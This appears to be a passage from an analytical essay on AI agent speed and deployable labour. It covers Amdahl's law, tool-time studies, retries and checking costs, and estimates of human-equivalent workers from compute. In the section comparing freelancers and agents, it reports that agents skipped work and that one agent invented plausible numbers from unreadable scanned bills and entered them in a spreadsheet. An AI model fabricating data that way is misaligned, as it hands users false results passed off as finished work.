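A better model can also finish sooner without producing tokens any faster, if it takes a more direct route. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives times for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer-use tasks. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The times come from simulations, and OpenAI attributes the speedup to better use of the computer. The speedup is nearly as large as the maximum from Astra's Fast mode, which is up to twice as fast at twice the price.

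### Amdahl's law

The five-minute wait is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that applies to any process in which only some of the steps get faster. Suppose generating tokens takes up a share p of the original task time, and generation becomes s times as fast. The new task time, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − p) + p/s, so

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If generation takes up a fraction p of the original task time, a faster model can speed up the task by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − p). For example, if generation accounts for half the original time, even instant generation would only halve the task time.

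A test by Cerebras, which made the chips for the first Ultrafast service, illustrates the law. On 31 July 2026 the company timed GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks such as preparing spreadsheets, reports and presentations. It ran the model on the Standard and Ultrafast tiers in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at the same medium reasoning setting. Er reports that Ultrafast finished the work 5.6 times as fast, with no loss of quality.

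If Ultrafast delivered the full 14-fold gain that OpenAI advertises, the law gives p ≈ 88%. The other 12% of the task time would limit any gain over the Standard tier to about 8.7-fold. A model at 125 times human speed, or about 19 times Standard speed, would finish these tasks 6.2 times as fast as Standard, only slightly more than the 5.6 times Ultrafast already achieves.

The 88% is a minimum, because the most OpenAI promises is 14-fold faster generation. If generation was only 10 times as fast during the test, it took up 91% of the original time, and the limit on the overall speedup is 11.5-fold. Cerebras also stands to benefit from the result, and Er's written account gives only the ratio, without the number of tasks or the times in minutes.

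Er reports a second test that fits the formula less neatly. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes. The models differ in behaviour as well as speed, so we can't tell from the 7-fold gap how much of the time was spent on generation.

### How much of the time goes on tools

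An agent is a model that works in a loop. It instructs a tool, for example to run a program or search the web, waits for the result, reads it and decides what to do next. Several research groups have measured how an agent's time divides between the model and its tools, and their results vary widely.

*JS²* (2026) reports that the model accounted for 99.9% of the time on short programming exercises, because running a few lines of code takes almost no time. On questions that required web searches, where the agent had to wait for pages to load, the model's share was between 60% and 72%.

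A few slow tool calls can account for much of the waiting. In the harder web research tasks in *SPORK* (2026), half of the tool calls took under 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Tools took 37% of the time on those tasks, compared with 19% for general research questions and 16% for tasks that query company databases (with a simulated delay of at least two seconds per query).

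Agents that work on larger pieces of software spend more of their time running tools. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that tools running on the agent's own machine took an average of 39% of the time across three sets of coding tasks, with average task times of 22 to 95 seconds. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took between 13% and 48% of the time, depending on the tasks and the agent software, which itself took up to 9%.

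*AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts setup time. Its tasks typically took 5 to 11 minutes. Setting up the agent and an isolated software environment for it to work in took 31% to 48% of that time, and the model accounted for only 40% to 45%. An operator could presumably prepare such environments in advance, but otherwise a faster model would not shorten the setup.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found that tools took a smaller share of the time, between 2% and 29%. They ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with two freely downloadable models on five benchmarks. The highest figures came from a benchmark with many web searches.

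Zhu and colleagues' data are closest to ordinary use. They cover about 4,300 sessions and 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex on their own projects. Tool calls took 59.8% of the time between a developer's request and the finished response, and generation took 41.0%, with a small overlap between the two.

The next table applies Amdahl's law to each result. Where a study gives only the share of time taken by tools, the table counts all the remaining time as the model's, which slightly overstates the possible gains.

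| Study and kind of work | Model's share of the time | Speed-up if the model gets 14 times as fast | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JS²*, short programming exercises | 99.9% | 14 | about 770 |
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks | 71–98% | 2.9–11 | 3.4–50 |
| *SPORK*, databases and web research | 63–84% | 2.4–4.5 | 2.7–6.3 |
| *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, several benchmarks | 52–87% | 1.9–5.2 | 2.1–7.7 |
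| *JS²*, web search | 60–72% | 2.3–3.0 | 2.5–3.5 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, coding | 61% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| *AgentCgroup*, tasks including start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Zhu and colleagues, developers' everyday use | 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

These shares depend on the model's starting speed. Yuan and colleagues served their models from two H100 chips, and in one test each copy produced about 30 tokens per second. In their web-heavy benchmark, tools took up to 28.7% of the time. If the model had been twice as fast, the same tools would have taken up to 45%. A study that starts with a slow model will therefore find a smaller share for tools and a larger gain from speeding up the model.

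The figure for everyday use is probably off in the other direction, because Zhu and colleagues' tool time includes some things that aren't really tools. When an agent calls a second agent to handle part of the job, all of the second agent's work counts as one tool call. In Yuan and colleagues' research tasks, such calls took 5 to 15 minutes on average, and a faster model would shorten them too. Tool time also includes waiting for the developer to answer a question or approve a command.

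Even so, much of the waiting in everyday use is for ordinary programs. Codex spent about three quarters of its recorded tool time in a function that agents mostly use to wait for a command already running. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all calls but 85% of total tool time.

Most requests spent hardly any time waiting for tools. The median response took 38 seconds, with a median of 29 seconds for generation and 0.3 seconds for tools. A faster model would therefore make most requests much quicker but save a much smaller share of the total hours.

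Faster generation also doesn't shorten the delay before the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimate this delay at 3.1 seconds per step for Codex, where a step is one turn of the agent's loop. The median step produced only 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds at Codex's median speed of 61 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, generating them would take a quarter of a second, but if the delay stayed the same, the whole step would take about 3.4 seconds instead of 6.1. A 12-fold increase in output speed would therefore make the step only 1.8 times as fast. Similarly, Shan and colleagues found that TileRT's lead came mainly from faster generation, while its delay before the first token was good but unexceptional.

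The initial delay can be shorter than this. When Yuan and colleagues ran their own server, reading the input took at most 9% of the model's time, because the server stored its results for earlier text and processed only what was new. When they ran more agents than the memory could hold, the server reprocessed much of the earlier text and generation slowed by up to two thirds. *JS²* also reports that queues replace generation as the main source of delay as more agents share a server.

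### People and agents on the same tasks

A more direct approach is to time people and agents on the same work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated through 2026, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete successfully. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend too much on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

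METR says agents finish sooner largely because they take fewer steps. An agent can often write a program in one go where a person writes it piece by piece, and it needs to look up less. METR's human times come from skilled contractors who were new to each task, which probably makes people look slower than they would be in their own jobs.

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues recorded every mouse click and keystroke of 48 freelancers. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers then gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT's agent, the commercial agent Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands, one using an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model.

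On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than the people, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast. They also took 96.4% fewer actions, though one agent action can write an entire file, while a person's action often covered only a short phrase. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. Some of their apparent speed came from skipping the work. When one agent could not read the figures on scanned bills, it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet.

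*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger ratio. It compared people with models on 220 tasks, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience had set from their own work. The tasks took people an average of 404 minutes, based on times that the professionals reported and other experts in the same occupation checked. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, so it needed about 4.5 minutes.

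GDPval and METR's tasks imply very different token counts. At 54 tokens per second, GPT-5 could write about 14,600 tokens in 4.5 minutes, or 2,200 for each hour of the professional's time. Epoch AI's figure for METR's software tasks is at least 100,000 per hour, about 46 times as many. GPT-5 may have run at a somewhat different speed, but that can't explain such a large gap. The nature of the tasks probably explains more of it. Most GDPval tasks come with precise instructions and end in a document that the model can write in one attempt, while a programmer often has to find an error, fix it and then find the next one. Whatever the cause, a speed-up measured on one kind of work can't be assumed to hold for another.

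The ratio of model speed to human speed does not necessarily rise as models improve. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said the model was over 11 times as fast as the professionals on GDPval, down from 90 times for GPT-5. OpenAI based the GPT-5.2 figure on historical measurements and may have calculated it slightly differently. But GPT-5.2 also did much better work, matching or beating the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, and it may well have spent longer on each task as a result.

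### Failed attempts and checking

All these comparisons time the model until it stops, which isn't the same as time to a usable result. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability w, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The user always needs a first attempt, needs a second with probability 1 − w, a third with probability (1 − w)², and so on. The sum is 1/w attempts on average, so

expected time per success = time per attempt ÷ success rate

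An agent that needs 10 minutes per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time takes 40 minutes per success. The 10 minutes has to be an average over all attempts, since failures can take longer than successes. Yuan and colleagues found that failed runs often took more turns of the loop than successful ones. On a data-analysis benchmark, one model failed at 95% of its file edits but kept trying, and it averaged 109 turns per task and took 786 on the longest. The same model averaged 18 turns when it could reason before acting.

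If a person has to check each attempt, the formula should also include the checking time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this from how long experts took to grade the work, 109 minutes on average. They considered a professional who tries the model once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough, and one who keeps trying until the model succeeds. They counted an attempt as successful if graders preferred it to the human version.

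| Model | Success rate | Minutes per attempt | Speed-up without checking | One attempt, then a person | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four OpenAI models but the worst to work with. A professional who kept trying it would have taken more than twice as long to finish a task as one who worked without it.

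For GPT-5, each attempt and its check take 113.5 minutes. Dividing by the success rate of 0.39 gives 291 minutes per success, compared with 404 minutes for doing the task unaided. If GPT-5 had produced its work instantly, each success would still have taken 279 minutes, and the speed-up would have risen only from 1.39 to 1.45.

Checking reduces the speed-up far more than retries do. With no checking time, GPT-5 would need about 11.5 minutes per success (4.5 ÷ 0.39) and would still be 35 times as fast as the professional. So where software can reliably check a result in seconds, most of the speed-up remains even with a mediocre success rate, and making the model even faster is worthwhile.

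If the model's success rate is too low, no increase in speed will save time. Trying the model once saves time on average only if the attempt and the check together take less than the success rate, w, multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task. With a 109-minute check and a task that takes a person 404 minutes, even an instantaneous model must succeed at least 27% of the time.

A better model can save more time even if it is slower. If GPT-5.2 took 37 minutes per attempt, eight times as long as GPT-5, but needed the same checking and succeeded 70.9% of the time, a professional would spend 206 minutes per success. That is about half the unaided time, and a much larger saving than GPT-5 gives. This calculation is rough because the 70.9% counts ties as successes.

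Patwardhan and colleagues' method tends to understate the time that models save. Their graders compared at least two pieces of work, which may take longer than deciding whether one is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that users learn to give better instructions after a failure and get quicker at checking, and that human work often needs checking too.

Work that loses to a professional's can still be useful. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If a client would accept all the others, GPT-5's success rate would be about 82% and the speed-up from repeated attempts about 2.9. However, the calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the losing entries.

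Wang and colleagues found that freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but those who relied on it for the entire task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. The evidence for the slowdown is weak, because about 12 of the 48 freelancers used AI at all and only about three of those used it for the entire task, who may also have been less experienced than the others.

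Dividing by the success rate fails when some tasks are beyond the model. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeds on about a third of these tasks, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed ones, its overall success rate is 50%, and the formula implies that three attempts will solve 87.5% of the tasks. They actually solve 62.5%, and no number of attempts will solve more than two thirds. It is sensible to stop after a few failures and give the task to a person, who can't start until those attempts have finished.

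Retrying also depends on noticing that an attempt has failed. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* presents the index's newest results. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Human judges still found only 15.8% of the best model's projects as good as the professional's.

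The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to replace human judges. It accepted 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. Even if the automated judge accepted every good project, at least 65% of those it accepted were not good enough. To check a 3D model or an animation properly, a judge has to open it in professional software and look around, and current agents are still weak at this. A loop of fast attempts and automated checks would have stopped before the work was good enough on most of the projects the automated judge accepted.

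Some work needs a success rate far above any in these tests. In an article for METR (2026), one of its method's main authors argues that tasks where errors are damaging and hard to detect are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The author also expects that as models fail less often, their failures will become more complicated and each will take a person longer to fix.

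## How much labour could one organisation deploy?

An organisation can get more work done by running more copies of a model, even if each copy runs no faster. The number of chips it has limits how many copies it can run. Steinhardt estimated that limit by noting that training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, and that the developer can use the same chips to run the model once training ends.

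### From training to running

OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train GPT-3. The model generates one token per forward pass, which takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, or two for each of its 175 billion weights. The same amount of computation used in training could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens per minute, day and night, would need about 3,400 years to think that many.

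The result depends mainly on how much text the model was trained on. Training on one token takes about as much computing as three forward passes, because the developer runs the model on the text and then works backwards through it to adjust the weights, which takes twice as much computing as the first step. Generating a token takes one forward pass, so the computing used to train a model can generate roughly three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the computing that trained it could generate about 900 billion.

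For 2030, Steinhardt started from two forecasts of the largest training run. An extrapolation from more than 500 earlier models gave 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations, and the forecasting site Metaculus gave 2.3 × 10²⁷. Steinhardt settled on 10²⁸, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3 used. The Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding about the best use of a training budget, implies that model size and training text should each grow by the square root of that increase, about 180-fold. This raises the 3,400 years to about 620,000. GPT-3 was also four times larger than ideal for its budget, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years.

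Steinhardt then allowed for developers running out of text. If high-quality writing were a hard limit, training text would grow only 8-fold. If developers had models write new training text and kept the best of it, the ratio of training compute to running compute could grow 300-fold. Steinhardt guessed between 12-fold and 200-fold, with 100-fold as the central figure, and finally forecast 1.8 million years of work. The forecast's middle 50% range was 400,000 to 10 million years.

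In the last step, multiplying GPT-3's 3,400 years by 100 for growth, and by 4 for GPT-3's excessive size, gives 1.36 million years rather than 1.8 million. Reaching 1.8 million takes growth of about 130-fold, but the stated range is so wide that the difference hardly matters. The 12-fold case gives about 160,000 years, well below the bottom of that range.

Steinhardt's forecast was cautious for its time. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky had estimated that the computing used to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies of it for a year. He assumed a training run 100 times as large as Steinhardt's, for which Steinhardt's method gives about 18 million years of work.

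All these figures are in round-the-clock years. Full-time work, at eight hours a day, five days a week, for 50 weeks, takes up 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so each of Steinhardt's years equals about 4.4 working years. The forecast of 1.8 million years is therefore about 7.9 million years of full-time work.

### How soon the work gets done

The 1.8 million years are the total work that a given amount of computing can produce. How soon that work gets done depends on the number of chips. Steinhardt reasoned that 1.8 million agents, each running at 5 times human speed, could each do a year's work in 2.4 months. But that requires running all 1.8 million copies at that speed simultaneously, which is as much thinking as 9 million people could do working without a break.

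The same essay assumes that training takes up to 1.2 years. If it takes the full 1.2 years, the same chips will need another 1.2 years to carry out those operations again. In that time they can run 1.5 million copies at human speed, a figure Steinhardt also reaches in a separate passage about how fast models could learn, or 300,000 copies at 5 times human speed. To finish them in 2.4 months, the organisation would need six times as many chips.

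The error is larger for the estimate at 125 times human speed. Steinhardt wrote that the organisation could run a fifth as many copies at that speed, so that 360,000 agents would each do a year's work in three days. Under Steinhardt's own k² rule, however, total output falls 5-fold and the number of copies falls 125-fold. That leaves 14,400 copies if the organisation starts from 1.8 million, or 2,400 if it starts from the 300,000 that the chips can run.

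| | Copies | Speed relative to a person | Equivalent people thinking round the clock | Time for 1.8 million years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chips, human speed | 1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 million | 1.2 years |
| Same chips, default speed | 300,000 | 5 | 1.5 million | 1.2 years |
| Same chips, accelerated | 2,400 | 125 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| Steinhardt's default version | 1.8 million | 5 | 9 million | 2.4 months |
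| Steinhardt's accelerated version | 360,000 | 125 | 45 million | 15 days |

The organisation could get 360,000 years of work from the training budget at the fast setting, after the 5-fold loss of output, but that work would take 1.2 years to do. In three days, each of the 2,400 copies would do one year of work, for a total of 2,400 years.

The real rate could be closer to Steinhardt's if training took less than 1.2 years, which is an upper limit, or if the organisation rented more chips. A developer that does the same training in less time must have more chips, and if training took only 2.4 months, the original claim about 2.4 months of work would be correct. Steinhardt thought renting might increase the number of copies about tenfold, but this is harder for a company that already uses a large share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026)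 puts OpenAI's share of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025 at 10% to 15%, so a tenfold increase would have taken all or nearly all of that computing.

Lower efficiency when generating text would reduce the number of copies. Steinhardt's method counts operations as if chips were equally efficient in training and in generating text. Dean assumes that chips achieve 40% of their theoretical arithmetic speed in training and 10% when serving customers. On those figures, the same chips would run about 375,000 copies at human speed instead of 1.5 million.

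### Comparisons with human workforces

The researcher Rose Hadshar converted Steinhardt's forecast into a number of human workers. Doing 1.8 million years of round-the-clock work in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people working normal hours. That is nearly as many as Germany's labour force of about 44 million, and more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers. If the work takes 1.2 years instead, the number falls to about 6.6 million.

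Hadshar also estimated how much work various groups of people do in a day. The world's PhD students do just over 8,000 round-the-clock years of study, Amazon's employees about 900 years of work, mathematicians just over 400 and AI researchers nearly 200. These are quick estimates based on headcounts that were easy to find. At the corrected rate, Steinhardt's 2030 model would do about 4,100 years of thinking a day, roughly 20 times as much as all the AI researchers. The accelerated version would do about 820 years, slightly less than Amazon's workforce and four times as much as the AI researchers.

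The corrected forecast is much smaller, but it is still a very large amount of labour for one organisation. For comparison, the world's largest employer has about 2.1 million staff. Steinhardt's method doesn't address whether a year of model output is worth a year of a person's work.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on the hardware it already had (90% interval 400,000 to 300 million). The estimate applies only to tasks that the models can do.

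Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models process in a day, in two ways, one of which starts from the hardware. OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Epoch AI assumed that these chips achieved 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, which gives about 10²⁵ operations a day. It estimated that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, which means 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

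The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT users sent about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens at an assumed average of 4,000 per message. Epoch AI added a quarter for other companies' software that calls the models, bringing the total to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person thinking at 380 words per minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by about 80 million workers. But at the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks, it would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do a day's work, so the same 19 trillion would equal only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI chose 7 million as a compromise between the two conversions because it was unsure how well software tasks represent other work.

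Earlier forecasters often divided the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would run only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's own estimate of 7 million workers is about 70 times as large, although Epoch AI describes the difference as around 500-fold. Part of the gap is due to working hours, since the brains run around the clock and Epoch AI's workers work eight hours a day. Counting the brains in eight-hour shifts gives about 350,000, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

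The brain-based figure is the least useful of the three for current models. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many operations a brain performs, and a model doesn't need to match a brain's computing to do a particular job. At about 500 billion operations per token, GPT-5 does a day's worth of software tasks with between a seventh and a seventieth of the computing that the brain-based method assigns to eight hours of work. But unlike the two token conversions, the brain-based method is meant to count workers who could do anything a person can.

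### Copies and speeds in *AI 2027*

Dean's supplement to *AI 2027* bases its calculation on the memory of a hypothetical 2027 chip. The chip has as much processing power as 100 H100s and costs about $600,000. It holds 17.8 terabytes in memory and can read 720 terabytes per second. Dean calculates what 1,000 of these chips could do with a model of 10 trillion weights.

To run as many copies as possible, the operator puts one complete model on each chip. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 5 terabytes. Dean reserves 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 for the copies' stored results, or KV caches. That is enough for 440 copies, each working on 20,000 tokens of text. For each forward pass, the chip must read the weights and all the stored results, 16 terabytes in total, which it can do 45 times per second. The 1,000 chips therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second,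 or 5.4 times human speed.

To get fast copies, the operator spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on them. Each pass reads 5.3 terabytes, and the ten chips together can read 7,200 terabytes per second, so each copy produces 1,350 tokens per second, or 162 times human speed. However, the 1,000 chips run only 1,000 copies. Raising speed 30-fold cuts the number of copies 440-fold and total output 15-fold. Under Steinhardt's rule, total output would fall about 5.5-fold.

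Both ends of the curve look optimistic. At two operations per weight, 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second need about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is the chips' maximum rate at half-byte precision, with their arithmetic units never pausing, but real systems are idle much of the time. The calculation also depends on heavy compression of the stored results. At the dimensions Dean gives for the model, each copy's 20,000 tokens produce at least 250 billion stored numbers, and the available memory allows at most a tenth of a byte for each. That is demanding but plausible, since compression of this kind is already in use.

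Dean states that the fast setting works only if communication between the ten chips causes no delay. At 1,350 tokens per second, a forward pass lasts 0.74 milliseconds. Dean's model has 250 layers. If each layer needs four exchanges between chips, as Epoch AI and Erdil assume for ordinary models, the chips would have less than a microsecond for each exchange, even if reading and arithmetic took no time.

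The scenario uses settings between these extremes. In early 2027, the leading AI company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 such chips. By the end of the year, it has 10,000 chips and a model a fifth as large, and runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. Measured in tokens, this is equivalent to 8 million people thinking round the clock in early 2027 and 31 million by the end of the year.

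Only 6% of the company's computing goes to these copies. Dean expects the experiments they design to use much more, up to 35% by the end of 2027, because extra researchers would be of little use without computing for their experiments. A company that wanted labour for another purpose could run many times more copies.

### Why the estimates differ

The next table puts the three forecasts on the same footing, using tokens per second and the human thinking rate.

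| Estimate | Share of computing counted | Operations per token | Tokens per second | Equivalent people thinking round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, 2030 | Chips used in training | 21 trillion | 12.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI, OpenAI in 2025 | All chips that run models | about 0.5 trillion | 220 million | 26 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 6%, for research agents | 20 trillion | 69 million | 8.3 million |

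Measured in tokens, OpenAI had already far exceeded Steinhardt's 2030 forecast in 2025. The 1.8 million years of thinking amount to about 470 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's models were processing that many in 25 days. Epoch AI's count doesn't separate the text models read from the text they write, but a person's 380 words per minute also includes reading.

Most of the difference comes from model size. Steinhardt's figures imply about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, a little more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for the chips running OpenAI's models. But they also imply a model with about 10 trillion weights, and GPT-5 probably uses a small fraction of that number for each token. Developers improved models without increasing the computation needed to run them as much as Steinhardt expected, which also helps explain why output speeds rose sooner than he forecast.

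The rest depends on what counts as a worker. Steinhardt uses only a rate of 380 words per minute to convert tokens into workers. At that rate, Epoch AI's figure would be equivalent to 80 million people working eight hours a day, while the lower conversion from software tasks gives 2.4 million for the same number of tokens. This 33-fold difference is larger than the uncertainty about OpenAI's hardware. The estimate from software tasks is arguably a better measure of labour because it starts from completed work, though the number of tokens varies a lot between kinds of work.

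### Updating the count for 2026

Newer hardware data make it possible to update Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the computing capacity, owned or rented, that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the amount of hardware with the same theoretical speed as one H100 at one-byte precision.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) derives the figure for OpenAI from the company's disclosure that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Allowing for rounding and for doubts about what OpenAI was measuring gives a median of 1.95 gigawatts. The company mostly rents Nvidia chips and tends to keep them for several years, so Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's stock reflects the mix of chips Nvidia sold in each period. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other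 equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s. The total comes to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

OpenAI used about half of this capacity to run models for its customers and the rest for research and training. The last column below is half of each developer's capacity multiplied by Epoch AI's 2025 ratio of 7 million workers to 480,000 H100-equivalents.

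| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Human-equivalent workers from half the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 million |

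Only OpenAI's half is based on reported figures. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, so it could probably have run fewer workers straight away. Any of the five could also have roughly doubled its number of workers by pausing its research.

Only forecasts are available for the end of 2026. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by December. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in its directory of data centres, estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 megawatts, or about 1,240 per megawatt. The site alone has more than twice the hardware that OpenAI was using to run all its models in the October 2025 estimate. If the forecasts were right and everything OpenAI added in 2026 supplied as much computing per megawatt as Abilene, its total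 would be 5.6 to 6.8 million H100-equivalents.

| | October 2025 estimate | End of 2025 | End of 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 1.74 million | about 6.2 million |
| Used to run models | 480,000 | 870,000 | 3.1 million |
| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 34 trillion | 123 trillion |
| Workers at 240,000 tokens per day | 80 million | 144 million | 510 million |
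| Workers at GPT-5's rate on software tasks | 2.4–24 million | 4.3–43 million | 15–153 million |
| Workers, scaled from Epoch AI's central estimate | 7 million | 13 million | 45 million |

The central estimate for the end of 2026 is therefore about 45 million human-equivalent workers, on tasks the models can do. It assumes that OpenAI still uses half its capacity to run models, and that the models need as much compute per token and as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did. Any of these assumptions could be off severalfold. The original estimate was already uncertain by a factor of more than ten in either direction, and more precise data on chips do little to reduce that uncertainty.

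Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in April it expected to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030. At Abilene's efficiency, that would be about 37 million H100-equivalents, or 270 million workers by the same method. But the figure comes from a company's pitch to its investors, and it is uncertain whether OpenAI can pay for that much hardware.

### How the length of the text changes the answer

The update above scales tokens in proportion to chips, but how many tokens a chip can produce depends heavily on how much text each copy is working with. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, and adjusts the estimates to match 111 benchmark runs of K2.6's predecessor. In these estimates, every user gets at least 35 tokens per second, about 4 times human speed.

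With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, a rack of 72 GB200 chips produces about 400,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI estimated that all the chips of this generation sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, the total falls to 6 billion. With 128,000, which is more typical of a long-running agent, it falls to 500 million, a fortieth of the 20 billion.

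Suppose all the chips OpenAI used to run models at the end of 2025 had performed like these per H100-equivalent. With short inputs, they would produce about 1.9 billion tokens per second, or 165 trillion a day. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, that is enough for 21 million to 207 million workers. With the longest inputs, they would produce about 4 trillion tokens a day, enough for 500,000 to 5 million workers.

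This transfer from one model to another is very rough, but agents normally have long inputs, so the lower figures are probably more accurate for work such as programming. An organisation that wants many workers has a strong reason to keep their inputs short, for example by giving each one only the files it needs.

### What organisations have obtained so far

Hardware sets an upper limit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much agent work its own researchers were using. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time per researcher per workday, equivalent to each researcher having one agent running day and night. Until June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the people worked.

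OpenAI doesn't say how many researchers it has. Epoch AI put the staff of all the frontier AI companies at roughly 10,000 in 2025. Even if OpenAI's research organisation were that large, the ratio would give only 31,000 agents running eight hours a day. If OpenAI gave its own agents 6% of its forecast capacity for the end of 2026 (the share in Dean's scenario), the central conversion would give more than 5 million workers.

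The two figures measure different things. Agent hours include waiting for programs to run and attempts that fail, but an agent can also do several hours of human work in one hour. Even at a generous ten human hours per agent hour, 31,000 agents would equal 310,000 workers. OpenAI also uses its chips to serve about a billion people and train new models, but its researchers' use of agents seems well below what the hardware would allow if the company made it a priority.

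The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of model input and output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a programmer's work for $1 to $10, when a programmer might cost $50 to $100. At that rate, $600 would buy 60 to 600 hours of work a day. The median researcher probably gets far less than 600 hours, because much of the usage probably goes on rereading long inputs, on failed attempts, and on checks and experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do.

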